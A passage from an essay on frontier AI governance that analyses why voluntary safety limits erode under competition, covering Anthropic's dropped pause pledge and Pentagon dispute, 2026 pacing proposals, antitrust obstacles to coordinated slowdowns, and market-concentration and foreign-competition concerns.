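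In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Sofi reports. GovAI replied that by this logic Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and thought the company was not doing enough of this.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is the best single piece of evidence that competition can undo a voluntary limit. The company had publicly held to the pledge since 2023 and, judging by its stated policies, was the most careful of the large developers. Its reason for dropping the pledge was not that it had found the danger to be smaller.

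Anthropic has since done more of what GovAI asked. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

An essay from the Anthropic Institute said that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow if it did.

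### A customer that punished limits

A company that is alone in keeping a limit can lose government business, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department later wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government cut ties with the company at the end of February 2026.

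Anthropic's rivals took the work after its break with the department. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and cited existing law and policy on surveillance and human control of weapons. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns, but the limits on military use of its models depended mainly on existing law.

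The contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, so Anthropic could bear to lose it. The supply chain label that followed was a greater threat because it could drive away every company that also sold to the military. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Here the government was the customer, and it punished the company that kept the limit. This is the opposite of a government's role in the prisoner's dilemma, where it makes compliance profitable by punishing defectors. A shared list is unlikely to protect developers from such pressure unless it also binds the public bodies that buy from them.

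Anthropic, the only company to comply, still benefited. Its chatbot, Claude, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and OpenAI's quick change to its contract suggests it was worried about its reputation. Customers can reward a company for keeping to a limit if they hear about it, and they heard about this one because the dispute was widely covered in the news. But few of them will ever hear that a company ran 72 attempts at a cyber test instead of ten.

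### The calls of September 2026

In July 2026 the leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware). Two months later their leaders began to call openly for coordination. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026).

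In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as a way to slow development without halting it. First, independent evaluators such as METR would get access to a company's systems similar to what employees have. The companies would then coordinate the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported him the same day.

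These statements don't show which game the companies are in. In both games a company is better off when its rival complies, so even a company that planned to defect would want the others to accept a limit. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, paused some training, and acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow down its releases. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This partly meets the requirements of a stag hunt, because outsiders can tell competitors whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

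On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor a model's behaviour. One aim was to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. A common measure would help companies compare themselves, but OpenAI concedes that the score doesn't show whether people can control the model.

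The US government responded with a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit.

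An unenforceable accord adds no penalty for defecting, so it can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. It might help in a stag hunt if the auditors publish their findings. As reported, though, the accord covers how companies supervise themselves, so two companies with equally good auditors could still have different rules on what their models may do.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had disclosed about its conduct.

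"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it, but their rivals can't tell. In a stag hunt, where complying is worthwhile only if others comply too, a rival that can't tell whether others are complying loses its reason to comply.

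The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. At first nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the programme, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

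*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government to study chemical companies in the programme. It found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found much the same, with members' plants releasing about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants of non-members. In their companion study, however, membership appeared to cut the number of accidents by roughly two thirds.

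The two games suggest a plausible explanation. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, so a manager has good reason to follow the programme's advice even if competitors ignore it. Most of the harm from emissions, however, falls on the neighbours, and a company that spends less on filters keeps the savings. If AI is similar, a voluntary list could work for failures that embarrass the developer, such as a chatbot that insults customers, but would do little to prevent harm to strangers that nobody traces back to the model.

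None of these studies was an experiment. Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the pollution results suggest that publishing a list may not be enough to make companies comply when doing so is expensive.

### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

If the leading developers agreed on a shared list, which is the obvious way to set one up, they could be committing a crime under competition law. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms (the rule of reason), but they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se* and condemn them without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that an agreement to limit output is a standard example, and that rivals who promise not to develop or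 sell a type of model are limiting output.

A safety argument may not protect a shared list of prohibitions from an antitrust challenge. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical code that stopped members from bidding against each other on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

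The risk depends on the design. The table draws on Felstead's analysis and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Arrangement | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| A company pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Developers warn each other about methods of attack and misuse | Little risk if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
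| Rivals agree directly to stop developing certain models | Could be illegal *per se* |
| A law forbids the models | No conspiracy, since the companies only obey the law |

The features that make an agreement between companies trustworthy also make it easier to prosecute under antitrust law. In a stag hunt, where each company benefits from cooperating only if the others do too, companies need firm promises, notice of breaches and consequences for anyone who breaks a promise. A prosecutor could use each of these as evidence that an agreement existed.

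Companies also risk lawsuits from state attorneys general and from private parties, who can sue for three times their losses. In September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They will have to prove that there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not count as one.

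American officials have mostly rejected an antitrust exemption for AI laboratories. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He mentioned a 2014 statement in which the two agencies accepted that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. That statement would cover a warning about a new way to get around a model's refusals, but probably not a joint decision to delay a model's release.

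The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks and needed no waiver to do so (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

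The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). They don't appear to have published new guidelines by early December 2026.

A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this service on 8 July and four weeks later withdrew a letter from 1987. A developer could therefore get an answer, but the department could later withdraw it, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

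Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred government regulation, because major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't make it harder for others to enter the market or grow. The sustainability chapter of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accepts agreements whose only purpose is to comply with precise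 prohibitions in a binding treaty, such as a ban on child labour. Developers could argue by analogy that they may agree not to help anyone make chemical weapons, though the chapter was not written for AI.

In another European case, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies would take a similar risk if they agreed not to do more than the shared list requires.

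European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would not hold bilateral talks with Anthropic about pacing, and that complying with EU law is an obligation, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of Amodei's proposal had already become law in Europe in August 2025. Huijts is less satisfied with that law, because it generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only for internal research. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved such a model.

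All this is a strong reason for regulators to set the list. If a law forbids a type of model, companies that comply are not conspiring. They can discuss technical methods with officials, and American law generally protects even rivals who jointly lobby for a prohibition.

Adding professional bodies doesn't remove the problem, as the engineers' case shows. In a more recent case, North Carolina's dental board, a state agency made up mostly of practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. Engineers and doctors could therefore draft entries and advise on tests, but officials with no stake in the market should make the final decision.

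### Whether a list would protect the largest companies

Ferguson suspects that large AI companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint and said that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

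The concern is economically sound, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. If tests and audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue spends less than 0.01% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%.

Experience with European data protection law supports the concern. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, when the law took effect in 2018. Websites cut their number of suppliers by about 15% and tended to drop the smaller ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by about 17%, and Google gained relative to its competitors. The change had partly faded by the end of the year.

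Exempting small companies would lower their costs but increase the risk of severe misuse, since a criminal needs only one capable model from one permissive developer. It would be better to exempt models that are clearly too weak to cause such harm. A start-up could run a cheap screening test and pay for the full one, such as the $72,000 cyber test, only if its model scored high. Governments could also run the tests for free.

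The type of entry also affects competition. A ban on selling tools that create fake nude images of real people costs an honest start-up almost nothing, while a duty to write lengthy risk reports favours companies with large legal departments. Regulators who want to keep the market open should therefore prefer a short list of prohibited outputs to a long list of required procedures.

Critics of the large companies have interests of their own. Cohere scored lowest in the 2025 grading of safety frameworks, so it would have to change more than most. Gomez may still be right about who should write the rules. He and Ferguson mainly object to companies helping design the regulations while claiming an exemption from competition law. Their objections apply much less to a list that public officials set after hearing from small developers as well.

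### Competition from abroad and from open weights

Developers that don't adopt a list can take customers from those that do. Chinese state media saw the September proposals as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, and Amodei's essay did mention widening the American lead. *China Daily* described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Chinese companies are unlikely to join a list that they think is meant to hold them back.

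How much competition matters depends on which prohibition on the list is at issue. An American developer that refuses to explain nerve agents loses hardly any income to a Chinese rival that doesn't refuse, because almost nobody pays for such help. The American developer therefore has little commercial reason to relax the rule, though the rule may prevent less harm because people can use the rival's model instead.

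Limits on the pace of development are different because they can reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best foreign ones. A two-month safety review that also delays work on the next model cuts the lead to four months if foreign developers keep working, and three such reviews eliminate it. An American company might accept the first delay and refuse the third. OpenAI and Anthropic both want other leading developers to slow down too, in large part because they would give up their lead by slowing down alone.

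Governments can apply a list to every company that sells in their territory, including foreign ones. The EU's prohibitions, for example, cover a Chinese or American company that offers its chatbot to Europeans. If the company stays out of the EU, it loses those customers, and its European competitors don't face a rival with looser rules there.

Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from an entry that forbids open release above a certain capability. A company that makes its money from other services and publishes its models to attract programmers would have to stop publishing its best ones, because adding a filter or checking customers' identities wouldn't be enough to comply. Drafters can soften the effect by setting the threshold high enough that most open models remain legal, and by letting the developer publish once defenders have had time to repair their software.

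The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join could still make the chemicals, but it lost customers and suppliers, so staying out became less attractive as membership grew. In terms of the two games, the trade ban lowered the payoff for defecting alone.

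Governments that share an AI list could forbid cloud companies in their territory to host a model that failed its test, and could refuse to buy products built on it. A foreign developer that earns money when businesses use its open models would then have a reason to comply. The effect would depend on how many large markets took part. If the United States stayed out, the developer could keep serving the world's largest group of AI customers, and American companies would have little reason to accept limits their own government had rejected.
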